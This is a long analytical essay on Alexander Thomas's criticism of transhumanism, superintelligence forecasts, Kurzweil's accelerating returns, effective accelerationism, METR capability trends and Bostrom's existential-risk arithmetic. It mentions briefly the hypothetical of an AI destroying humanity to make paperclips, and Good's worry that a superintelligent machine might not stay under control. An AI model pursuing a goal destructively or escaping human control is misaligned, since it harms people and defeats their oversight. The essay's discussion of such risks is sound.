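# Alexander Thomas on superintelligence, the singularity and AI-futurist narratives

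## Alexander Thomas and the AI futures he criticises

Alexander Thomas is a British filmmaker and academic at the University of East London who writes against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically enhance human capacities. Much of his writing is about artificial intelligence. Many transhumanists expect superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. Some expect it to bring on a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, or merges with it, and transforms history. Thomas thinks that people who forecast such a future are wrong about its causes. He argues that market competition, military rivalry and a wealthy elite are pushing AI in a particular direction, and that calling this direction destiny denies the public a democratic choice about it.

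### From the 2017 essay to the 2025 article

Thomas came to the subject from the arts. He studied English literature and philosophy at Cardiff, then creative writing at St Andrews and directing at Westminster. His University of East London staff page, *Dr Alexander Thomas*, lists four short films, including *Beverley*, which won 38 awards and reached the Oscar longlist. He teaches media production and hosts a podcast about the future.

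Thomas was still a doctoral student in July 2017, when The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, published his essay *Super-intelligence and eternal life* (Thomas, 2017). In it he argued that when some students take pills to improve their results, others come under pressure to do the same. Genetic engineering or implants would increase that pressure, because anyone who refused an enhancement that competitors had accepted would risk falling out of economic life. "We literally have to transcend in order to conform", he wrote. He thought that states were open to the same pressure, and that governments that distrust one another could rush into an arms race over superintelligent AI, although the technology calls for the utmost care.

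Thomas saw this path leading to a small elite with almost all the wealth and the most powerful technologies in history, and a mass of people whom automation had left without a function and dependent on the elite's benevolence. His evidence came from the present, including the deaths of migrants, cuts to health and social care in Britain and the concentration of wealth. He extrapolated with some confidence from these conditions to a world of superintelligent machines, writing that existing inequities will "surely be magnified".

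Thomas completed his doctorate in December 2022. His thesis, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2022), argues that transhumanists imagine technology as a tool that reason can turn to any end, and that they neglect the economic and political setting in which firms and governments develop it. In January 2024, Thomas (2024) made a shorter case in *Transhumanism*, an article in The Conversation about technology billionaires and Neuralink, Elon Musk's company for connecting brains to computers. Bristol University Press published the book that grew out of the thesis in July 2024, under the same main title and with a free digital edition.

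In May 2025, Eleanor Drage interviewed Thomas for a podcast on gender, feminism and technology. According to the summary in AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2025), he described transhumanists as people obsessed with extremes, who expect AI to bring either radical abundance or total extinction, and who reduce life to information processing, which he called a kind of "IQ fetishism". Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in an Italian journal of political philosophy, examines the "up wing", which the futurist F. M. Esfandiary proposed in 1973 as a replacement for left and right. Up-wingers accept no human limitation as permanent and look to technology to remove it. Thomas finds this outlook among the leaders of the largest technology firms and close to the American government. He groups its political uses under three words: hierarchy, the ranking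 of people by intelligence; exit, the wish of the rich to escape common obligations; and scale, the use of an immense imagined future to make present injustices look small. In 2017 he had worried mainly about what competition would do to human bodies and minds, but by 2025 he was writing about who holds power now.

### The futures at issue

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the basic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same again. Good argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

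Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, quotes the passage only up to those words. Good's sentence goes on to add a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The omission matters for a critic of techno-optimism because the missing words show that doubt about control was present at the start. Good also showed only what might follow if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. His definition doesn't establish whether anybody will, or how quickly each generation of machines would improve on the last.

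In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." His essay made "singularity" the popular name for the idea. Good had imagined a machine that would do humanity's inventing for it, but Vinge expected humans to lose their leading role altogether.

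Some transhumanists respond to that prospect by proposing to merge with the machines. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, expects humans and computers to merge, and he has written about the possibility of copying a human mind into digital form. He bases his forecasts on the exponential growth of computing power. In Kurzweil's future, people can take part in the singularity. This connects his prediction about AI to the transhumanist programme of enhancement, since a superintelligent machine would not enhance people unless they merged with it.

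By the time the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the word "singularity" had picked up several meanings. Thomas mentions three: the fusion of humans and machines, the explosion that Good described, and the moment when humans can no longer understand or predict the world ("as if they ever ...", he adds). Bostrom preferred "intelligence explosion" as the more exact term. Thomas's own early essay illustrates why. In it, he defined the singularity as an explosion of machine intelligence through rapid self-redesign and reported that Kurzweil expects it by 2029. But Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level AI; he puts the singularity, as he defines it, in 2045.

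Thomas's tone about superintelligence has become more sceptical over the years. In 2017 he called the fear of it quite right and took seriously the idea that a badly directed AI might destroy humanity in order to make paperclips. In the book he wrote of "AI hype" around ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's systems of 2022 and 2023, and called those who held that language models only recombine the text they have learned from "more sober commentators". By 2025 he was speaking of "AI-inspired fantasy". His central argument does not depend on this scepticism. If competition and concentrated wealth steer the development of AI, they do so whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible. The passages in which he treats the forecasts as a distraction from real problems are more open to challenge, because they become less convincing as AI systems become more capable.

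### The plan of the book

Thomas describes the book as an immanent critique, meaning he judges a doctrine by the values its adherents profess. He takes those values from a sentence by Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two founders of the modern movement, who wrote in 2013 of transhumanism's need for "inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge". He does not dispute these values, but asks whether enhancement technologies could realise them under advanced capitalism, his term for the present economic order of market competition, concentrated wealth and powerful technology firms. He sets a concept of his own against each value.

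Thomas contrasts the continuous questioning of knowledge with *Data Totalitarianism*. He argues that technology firms and transhumanists both want to turn everything, including human behaviour, into data that they can predict and control, and that this crowds out kinds of understanding that nobody can measure or sell. He contrasts plurality with *Transcendent Conformity*, in which advocates promise enhancement as liberation but competition makes it compulsory. The students taking pills are the simplest example. He contrasts inclusivity with *Systemic Dehumanization*. In his account, when automation makes many people economically superfluous and a philosophy of enhancement ranks people by their capacities, those at the bottom may come to count for little or nothing, and he warns that this could lead to genocide.

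Thomas makes the same criticism of all three. He argues that transhumanism and capitalism share an instrumentalism, a habit of treating nature, people and moral questions as material to be used efficiently without examining the ends. He takes the idea from Marx and the Frankfurt School, the group of twentieth-century German social theorists that included Herbert Marcuse and Theodor Adorno. A market rewards whatever increases profit, and an engineer of human enhancement improves whatever can be measured, such as lifespan or IQ, but neither process includes asking what the improvement is for.

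Thomas's conclusion varies in strength. In the opening chapter he "questions whether" the three values are realisable, and later he calls inclusivity "unlikely". In the last chapter he claims that none of the values can be realised in an advanced capitalist context. The weaker claim is easier to defend. To establish the stronger one, he would have to show that no regulation, public provision or collective bargaining within a market economy could spread the benefits or protect those who decline them. Even the stronger claim applies only under advanced capitalism, which Thomas allows may not last. He also notes that the "techno-progressive" wing of the movement, whose best-known figure is the sociologist James Hughes, already wants social reform to accompany the technology.

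### Why Thomas does not defend human nature

The best-known critics of transhumanism have wanted to preserve the human species as it is. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in 2004, having earlier argued that humans share a unique essence he named "Factor X". Leon Kass, who advised President George W. Bush, feared that technical mastery of human nature would produce contented, mediocre people without love or longing. Thomas gives this argument "little or no attention".

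He leaves it aside because he does not believe in what it defends. His starting point is critical posthumanism, a body of theory associated with Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti. Its proponents reject the picture of the human being as a self-contained, rational individual who stands apart from nature. They argue that people have always developed together with their tools, with other species and with one another, and that there was never a finished human nature for technology to spoil. Despite the name, they do not plan to replace humanity with a successor species. Thomas therefore does not object to change itself, but he does object that transhumanists picture a free individual choosing upgrades from outside, when the person choosing already depends on employers, markets and machines.

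In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment and its trust in science and critical reason. Thomas agrees about this origin but considers it a fault, because thinkers in that tradition who treated reason as the defining human trait also used it to rank some humans below others.

Fukuyama's followers could object that if there is no human essence, it is hard to say what "dehumanization" takes away. Thomas acknowledges this difficulty in his final chapter, where he warns that a theory that removes every distinction between the living and the lifeless leaves no ground for ethical objection. He also grants that human rights may prove vital against the worst uses of technology. He therefore proposes a provisional idea of humanity, open to revision and centred on compassion for other beings rather than on reason. A conservative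 critic might answer that this is either a new Factor X or a preference with no justification.

### Who counts as a transhumanist

For the purposes of the book, Thomas counts as a transhumanist anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement of human beings, whether or not they have joined an organisation or signed a declaration. He therefore includes Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for medicine that would greatly extend human life, although neither accepts the label. Even Bostrom and Hughes, whom he also includes, have grown uneasy with it. In 2025 he called transhumanism a "capacious and inclusive term".

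The wide definition makes sense because people can drop the transhumanist label without changing their minds. Thomas suggests two possible motives, the movement's reputation for zealotry and its public links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A critic who let each person opt out would be left studying small societies and fringe political parties while the ideas spread through wealthy companies under other names. The entry on transhumanism in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology also includes AI, in the form of the belief that conscious machines will eventually make humans of flesh obsolete.

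Thomas risks holding one person responsible for another's opinions, because the people he groups together disagree about fundamentals. More favours free markets, while Hughes favours democratic government. The philosopher Julian Savulescu would make moral enhancement compulsory, which More's principle of self-direction rules out. Thomas acknowledges these divisions and often uses them, but they are a particular problem for an immanent critique, which works only against people who hold the values in question. Savulescu does not promise plurality, so Thomas cannot accuse him of breaking that promise. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who supports transhumanism, openly accepts harm to many people for the sake of progress, so proof of its unequal results would hardly embarrass him. Thomas needs moral premises of his own against writers like these, because a charge of inconsistency would have little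 force.

The definition fits least well when Thomas moves from enhancement to the AI industry. He observes that OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and that this term is deeply embedded in transhumanist thinking. But a term's history is weak evidence of what its current users believe. An engineer may want to build such a system for profit or for science without wanting to alter the human body or have machines take humanity's place. Kurzweil is a much easier case. He has argued for decades that humans should merge with their machines, so he is a transhumanist by any definition based on what a person advocates, whatever he prefers to call himself.

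## Is the singularity inevitable? Kurzweil, exponential growth and the market

Forecasts of the singularity usually start from a graph. Computing power has multiplied for decades, and anyone who extends the line far enough arrives at a date when machines overtake people. Thomas does not dispute the line. He disputes the step from a trend to a law of history. He never numbers his premises, but a reader can reconstruct the argument in three:

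1. Forecasters such as Kurzweil take a past trend and treat it as a law that the future must obey.
2. Investors, competing firms and armed forces produced the trend, for reasons of their own.
3. People could arrange investment, competition and military spending differently.

He concludes that anyone who calls the trend a law hides decisions that particular people are making. He thinks defenders of the free market do much the same. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher called the feeling that markets cannot be reimagined "capitalist realism", and Margaret Thatcher expressed it in the slogan "there is no alternative". Thomas answers that laws, regulations and technical systems made markets look natural, and he takes the same view of technological progress.

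The second premise makes the third harder to defend. If competition drives the trend hard enough, nobody may be able to opt out, in which case Thomas's account also makes the trend inevitable, but for a different reason.

### Moore's law and accelerating returns

In 1965, Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, a roughly thousandfold increase (2^10 = 1,024). "Moore's law" now usually means that computing power doubles every 18 months, with no end date. At that rate, ten years contain 6.67 doublings, which is about a hundredfold increase. The two versions describe growth in different quantities, and their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of about ten.

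Thomas points out that Moore's prediction was never a law and that later writers stretched it from transistors to technology in general. The trend it describes may itself depend on human plans. A chip company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts has to spend enough to keep up, and when all companies do this, they help make the forecast come true.

Kurzweil could accept all of this, because his own law is much wider. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to progress faster. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology. He concludes that the rate of progress grows exponentially. In a piece on the website Edge, he describes Moore's law as only the fifth paradigm of exponential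 growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. On this view, when one technology is exhausted, another takes over and the trend continues.

Kurzweil also holds that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. If the rate after *t* years is 2^(t/10) times the initial rate, a century brings nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress at the initial rate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil complains that most forecasters ignore this "historical exponential view". He says they overestimate the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term because they ignore the growth.

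Kurzweil defends his view with the example of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through the project, researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome, which looked like failure. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 per cent into more than 100. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, Kurzweil calls this "right on schedule". The example is good evidence that people judge exponential growth badly by intuition, but much weaker evidence for a law, since governments had chosen the goal and were paying for the work.

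Kurzweil has also been less successful at predicting finished products than at predicting growth curves. He wrote that his models had predicted the developments of the 1990s, and that "we can be confident" of continued exponential growth for the foreseeable future. In the same passage he forecast that by 2009 computers would disappear and devices would write displays directly onto people's retinas. Components can improve on schedule even if nobody builds, buys or permits a particular product.

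Kurzweil takes markets into account, having learned their importance as an inventor. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because "all the market's enabling forces are not in place at the right time", and that he began to study trends so that he could "catch the wave". He treats the market as something to predict, and Thomas objects that citizens can change it.

When Thomas discusses unemployment, he makes the kind of extrapolation he objects to in Kurzweil. He faults economists who reason that technology will always create new jobs because it always has, and writes that they fail to consider "the implications of continued exponential growth in computing capabilities". But he then gives a fair hearing to the economic historian Aaron Benanav, who blames weak demand for labour on economic stagnation rather than on machines.

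### Destiny and salvation

Thomas says that Kurzweil draws a "law-like teleological certainty" from his curves. A teleological account explains a process by the end it moves towards. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is also critical, similarly describes Kurzweil's law as an attempt to prove that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

The charge fits only part of what Kurzweil says. It doesn't fit his appeal to positive feedback, which is an ordinary cause. If better computers help engineers design better computers, progress can speed up without any goal pulling it forward, and it can slow down again when money, energy or ideas run short. The charge does fit his history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a last one in which "the universe wakes up". Thomas also quotes his prediction that human-machine intelligence will eventually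 saturate the universe. Kurzweil calls this "the destiny of the universe", a claim that no graph of computing power can support.

Thomas reads Kurzweil's account of the singularity as religious. He relies on the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who studied at a Bible school and found that Kurzweil's epochs resembled the ages into which her teachers divided history. She also compares Kurzweil's "pattern", which he expects to survive the body, to the soul. The anthropologist Beth Singler adds more parallels, including an all-knowing being, an escape from the flesh and prophets who work for Google. The philosopher John Gray doubts that anybody would be saved. He argues that death "triumphs unnoticed" if a mind dissolves into a cloud of information, because the individual has died.

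Thomas concludes, "These dreams are not science, they are religion." The resemblance is real, but it can't show that a forecast is false. People may want something for religious reasons and still be right that engineers will build it. Kurzweil also attaches dates to his predictions, so they can fail, as his prediction of retinal displays for 2009 did. The comparison with religion is more useful for explaining why some believers find the forecast so attractive, and why they speak of destiny when their evidence would support only a probability.

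### How an option becomes compulsory

Thomas's own explanation of the trend is Transcendent Conformity, which grew out of his early example of students who take pills because others do. When someone adopts an enhancement that gives an advantage, such as a better memory for exams, rivals adopt it too. The advantage then disappears, but the expense and the dependence remain, and anyone who refuses the enhancement is worse off than before others adopted it. Thomas compares this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe to get a better view, an image he takes from Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy.

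The competition also leads people to acquire the enhancements that examiners, employers or armies reward, whether or not these improve their lives. Sarewitz suggests that the most enhanced people today are probably American soldiers, and that few would want to change places with them in combat. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han argues that people in market societies have learned to treat themselves as projects in need of constant improvement, so they experience the pressure to compete as their own ambition.

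Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. Each competitor would prefer that nobody enhanced than that everybody did, but whatever the others do, each does better by enhancing. Some enhancements, such as a treatment that prevents dementia, are worth having even if everyone else has them too, so Thomas's account is more convincing about exam results than about health.

His main example from existing technology is high-frequency trading, in which computer programs buy and sell securities in fractions of a second. He follows Katherine Hayles's analysis. A firm with a faster program beats its rivals to a profitable trade, so the rivals have to buy speed as well. Human traders cannot react quickly enough, so the machines make the decisions. The programs need simple strategies to be fast, and they use feints and misinformation against one another. As a result, sudden market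 failures can happen before anyone has time to intervene. Hayles thinks that the practice contributes nothing to the real economy. An economist might answer that it makes trading cheaper for everyone else, but the example still shows firms paying for an advantage that competition soon removes. It also shows where Thomas thinks the process may lead, because the human traders were replaced by faster machines rather than becoming faster themselves.

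Thomas extends the account to states. He quotes Chris Hables Gray, who writes about war and technology, to say that profit and military priorities are the main influences on science in this century. He also cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2019 that people used AI for spying, selling, killing and gambling. Vinge, who shared Thomas's fear of a careless arms race, compared nations' competition over superintelligence to an avalanche and called superintelligence "the ultimate weapon". Thomas suggests that Vinge sees it as a weapon because he has a competitive world in mind, and that people in a collaborative world might use it for something else.

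For a single firm or country, continuing the race is practically inevitable, since stopping alone means losing. But that depends on conditions, whereas Kurzweil claims his law holds under all of them. If someone changes the rewards, the behaviour changes. A stock exchange, for example, could impose the same short delay on every order, which would make extra speed worth very little. States have no higher authority to impose a delay, so they would have to agree on one and find ways to check that nobody was cheating.

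Thomas insists that Transcendent Conformity is not technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt. He calls it a "contingent critique" and wants "resistance and change". Yet he also finds it "difficult to conceive" of a stable competitive system that could withstand the technologies now developing. His proposed remedy in that chapter, education that makes people aware of how technology shapes them, does not remove the competitive pressure he describes. A student who understands the race for better marks still loses by leaving it. Awareness could help indirectly, by leading people to demand a binding rule that would limit the competition.

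### Patrons and accelerationists

Thomas believes that some people have an interest in making the trend look unstoppable. The historian Elise Bohan, herself a transhumanist, reports that technology billionaires are spending enormous sums on transhumanist projects, and she counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the believers. James Hughes says that by 2009 free-market transhumanists had replaced progressives as leaders of Humanity+, the movement's largest organisation, with support from groups backed by the investor Peter Thiel. Thomas even says one could claim that "capitalism itself is becoming a transhumanist endeavour".

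This evidence is uneven. Bohan is an enthusiast, and enthusiasts tend to overestimate their movement's influence. Thomas also follows her in citing Google's employment of Kurzweil as a sign of transhumanist influence, but Kurzweil led the development of the first software that could read printed text in any font, so a search company had an ordinary reason to hire him. A deeper problem is the tension between Thomas's two accounts of the rich. In his chapter on capitalism, which follows Marx, even the capitalist is "hostage to the systemic process" and must grow or lose to competitors. In his passages on Silicon Valley, a few men with peculiar beliefs shape the future. These accounts are compatible if competition explains why companies build AI at all, while their owners' beliefs influence what they build and how they defend it. But then replacing the owners would change rather little, and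 their beliefs matter less than some of his rhetoric suggests.

Thomas's best evidence that inevitability serves as a political argument comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its adherents want AI developed as fast as possible under free markets, and its founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's manifesto tells readers to stop fighting "the thermodynamic will of the universe" and continues: "You cannot stop the acceleration. You might as well embrace it." The philosopher Émile Torres, whom Thomas follows here, objects that we can't derive how people should behave from a theory of how the universe behaves. Another weakness of the manifesto is that there would be little reason to urge people to stop resisting acceleration if they couldn't stop it.

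The investor Marc Andreessen, who has adopted the e/acc label, makes the same mistake in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. He describes markets and technology as a single "techno-capital machine" and lists its enemies, including sustainability, technology ethics and social responsibility. If these could hold progress back, as he fears, then progress depends on political choices, and he is arguing for the ones he prefers.

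Andreessen's "patron saints" include Nick Land, a British philosopher who welcomed the prospect of capital and machines discarding humanity. Thomas finds Land's later racism repellent but his earlier work useful, because Land says openly what might follow if only the market guided the merger of people and machines. The left-wing accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams took the opposite view of capitalism, arguing in their own manifesto that patents and monopolies hold technology back. Their disagreement with Land helps Thomas's argument, because both sides want faster technology but expect entirely different societies from it.

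### The pace of AI since 2024

When Thomas wrote of "AI hype", GPT-4 was the leading example, and progress since then has been very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a tester can check.

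People inside the field have also underestimated the pace of progress. In mid-January, a METR researcher made forecasts for 2026. A month later, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Thomas preferred "sober commentators" who held that language models only recombined their training text, a view that now looks mistaken.

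The growth rate keeps changing. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spent a sizeable share of their computing budget on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet. Kurzweil would welcome a shorter doubling time, but the post links it to a particular burst of investment.

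The figures for hardware show the same trend. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that total installed capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022. Higher spending explains much of this growth. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These figures clearly support Thomas's second premise, that investment and competition produce the trend.

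Researchers can now also measure Kurzweil's feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

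Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is Transcendent Conformity among companies. The public cannot inspect the best evidence on how fast AI is advancing because the companies developing it are afraid of one another.

These measurements don't show that the trend is unavoidable, because they all come from years in which companies were trying to go faster. They aren't evidence of what would happen if companies or governments tried to slow down. Mowshowitz, who finds the pace alarming, writes in the same post that "we could stop the labs" and that the labs could choose to stop. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.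 This concentration supports Thomas's worry about who holds power, but it also means that fairly few governments would have to agree to a slowdown.

Progress is more uneven than the headline figure suggests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters he was not surprised.

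Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan developed a wider position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Thomas could use this argument to reject inevitability without calling the technology hype. A hospital or a court may take years to change its procedures, which gives the public time to argue about what it wants. However, the argument conflicts with Thomas's own theory of Transcendent Conformity, which predicts that rivals will not allow such delays because whoever adopts first gains an advantage. If he is right, institutions will slow AI down only where they have some protection from competition.

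## Bostrom, existential risk and the value of future lives

Thomas objects to how much weight Nick Bostrom gives an imagined future in present decisions. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and did more than anyone to make existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, an academic subject. His papers also supplied much of the reasoning for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. If Bostrom is right, slightly lowering the chance of extinction may do more good than saving millions of people from hunger. Thomas thinks this conclusion is dangerous and the calculations behind it are groundless.

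### The calculations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while starlight goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars, that advanced computers could draw enough energy from each star to perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at once, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. He added a biological estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a mind. With ten billion humans around each star, the loss would still exceed 10^13 lives a second. Thomas quotes only the larger figure.

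Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although his argument may appear to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Thomas reports this conclusion fairly. It sharply separates Bostrom from the effective accelerationists, although Thomas, following Émile Torres, places them in the same ideological family.

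Ten years later, Bostrom offered a more cautious version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. This calculation includes no space travel or digital minds. Thomas leaves it out, which makes Bostrom's case look more dependent on science fiction than it is.

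The passage that Thomas does quote uses a figure of 10^52 future lives, nearly all of them digital. Bostrom gives this figure a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and imagines reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10^-20. He writes that this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But his inputs give 10^30, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. Thomas quotes the sentence accurately and doesn't notice the error. Since an error of that size makes no difference to the argument, Thomas has some reason to suspect that the numbers do more to impress readers than to inform them.

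The philosopher David Thorstad has examined why such estimates are too high. The first part of his *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* concerns cumulative risk, which can be illustrated with Bostrom's cautious figures. To last a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries. If every century carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, people who survived this one could expect only about four more. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 would then save about 50 lives rather than a hundred million, assuming a billion people per century. Bostrom's calculation works if somebody lowers the total risk over the whole billion years, but people can mostly act only on the dangers of their own time.

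Bostrom therefore needs the risk to fall steeply in later centuries, and he gives reasons to expect this. A disaster on one planet couldn't destroy a civilisation with many colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee dangers. So even the cautious calculation, which leaves out space settlement and superintelligence, may depend on them to keep people alive long enough.

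### What the numbers leave out

Thomas objects to any attempt to calculate humanity's chances of destroying itself, which he writes "requires significant hubris". He prefers the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of fifty-fifty by 2100 because readers can take it as "a kind of shrug". According to Thomas, Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to put the danger by 2100 below 20 per cent. Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, sets the minimum at 25 per cent and gives no date.

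Bostrom admits that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement, but he argues that a danger can be serious even if nobody can measure it. His example is a cave that someone avoids because it might contain a hungry lion. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a large risk for lack of statistics, but it doesn't support a calculation that depends on a change of 10^-20, because nobody can tell whether a given action would lower the risk by that much or raise it. Bostrom comes close to conceding this when he argues that saving a billion lives would change total existential risk, for better or worse, by an amount that matters more than the lives themselves. We can't use the number of possible future lives to decide what to do if we don't know whether an action raises or lowers the risk.

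Longtermist philosophers have noticed this difficulty too. Beckstead (2013), a dissertation that longtermists regard as foundational, includes a chapter on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Beckstead argues that if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, and some outcomes could be infinitely good, then even the remotest chance of an infinitely good outcome outweighs everything else in every decision. On this view, a housing programme for the poor would be valuable mainly because it might eventually lead to something infinitely good. Beckstead finds this strange, but he also shows that theories that avoid it have their own awkward consequences.

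Thomas's criticism of how Bostrom treats intelligence is partly justified. Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Thomas infers that Bostrom values sentient intelligence above everything, understands it narrowly and ranks lives by how much of it they have. Thomas also cites an old email in which Bostrom used a racist slur and asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom repudiated the email in 2023, but Thomas criticises him for leaving open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The email is a reason to read Bostrom's use of the word "intelligence" with care. In the 2013 paper, though, "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and a cumulative culture, which describes a kind of life and doesn't rank individuals. Bostrom also writes that intelligence is not sufficient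 for a good future. He would count it as a catastrophe if clever machines without consciousness replaced humanity, and he suggests that a technologically mature civilisation that did nothing for suffering wild animals might also have failed.

A related criticism, which Thomas takes from Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, is much harder to answer. They argue that Bostrom merges the duty to prevent extinction with a duty to develop humanity along transhumanist lines. Bostrom's definitions support their reading. In 2002 he listed as an existential disaster any future in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. A peaceful society that lived contentedly for a million years and chose never to pursue advanced technology would therefore count as an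 existential disaster, just as extinction would. People can want very much to prevent extinction without accepting that classification.

Thomas also says that Bostrom judges from "the point of view of the Universe", a phrase utilitarians use for complete impartiality, and so ignores the particular situation from which everyone reasons about ethics. Bostrom's argument from the large number of possible future lives does depend on this standpoint. In 2003 he considered someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten living people's lives by perhaps 40 years on average, which makes it one great tragedy alongside poverty and disease.

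Bostrom has other arguments, however. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project, and he mentions a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, defends the strong view without assuming that only consequences matter. Loyalty to the human future is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it isn't a reason to let a billion people die to reduce existential risk by 10^-20.

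### "Mere ripples" and lives in rich countries

Thomas's most serious charge is that an immense future makes present suffering look trivial. He relies on Torres, a former longtermist who is now a fierce critic of the movement, and on the phrase "mere ripples" from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom lists disasters including both world wars and the Black Death, and writes that, "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", they are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom also says that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable, and that even a Nazi-style regime lasting only a decade would be extremely horrible.

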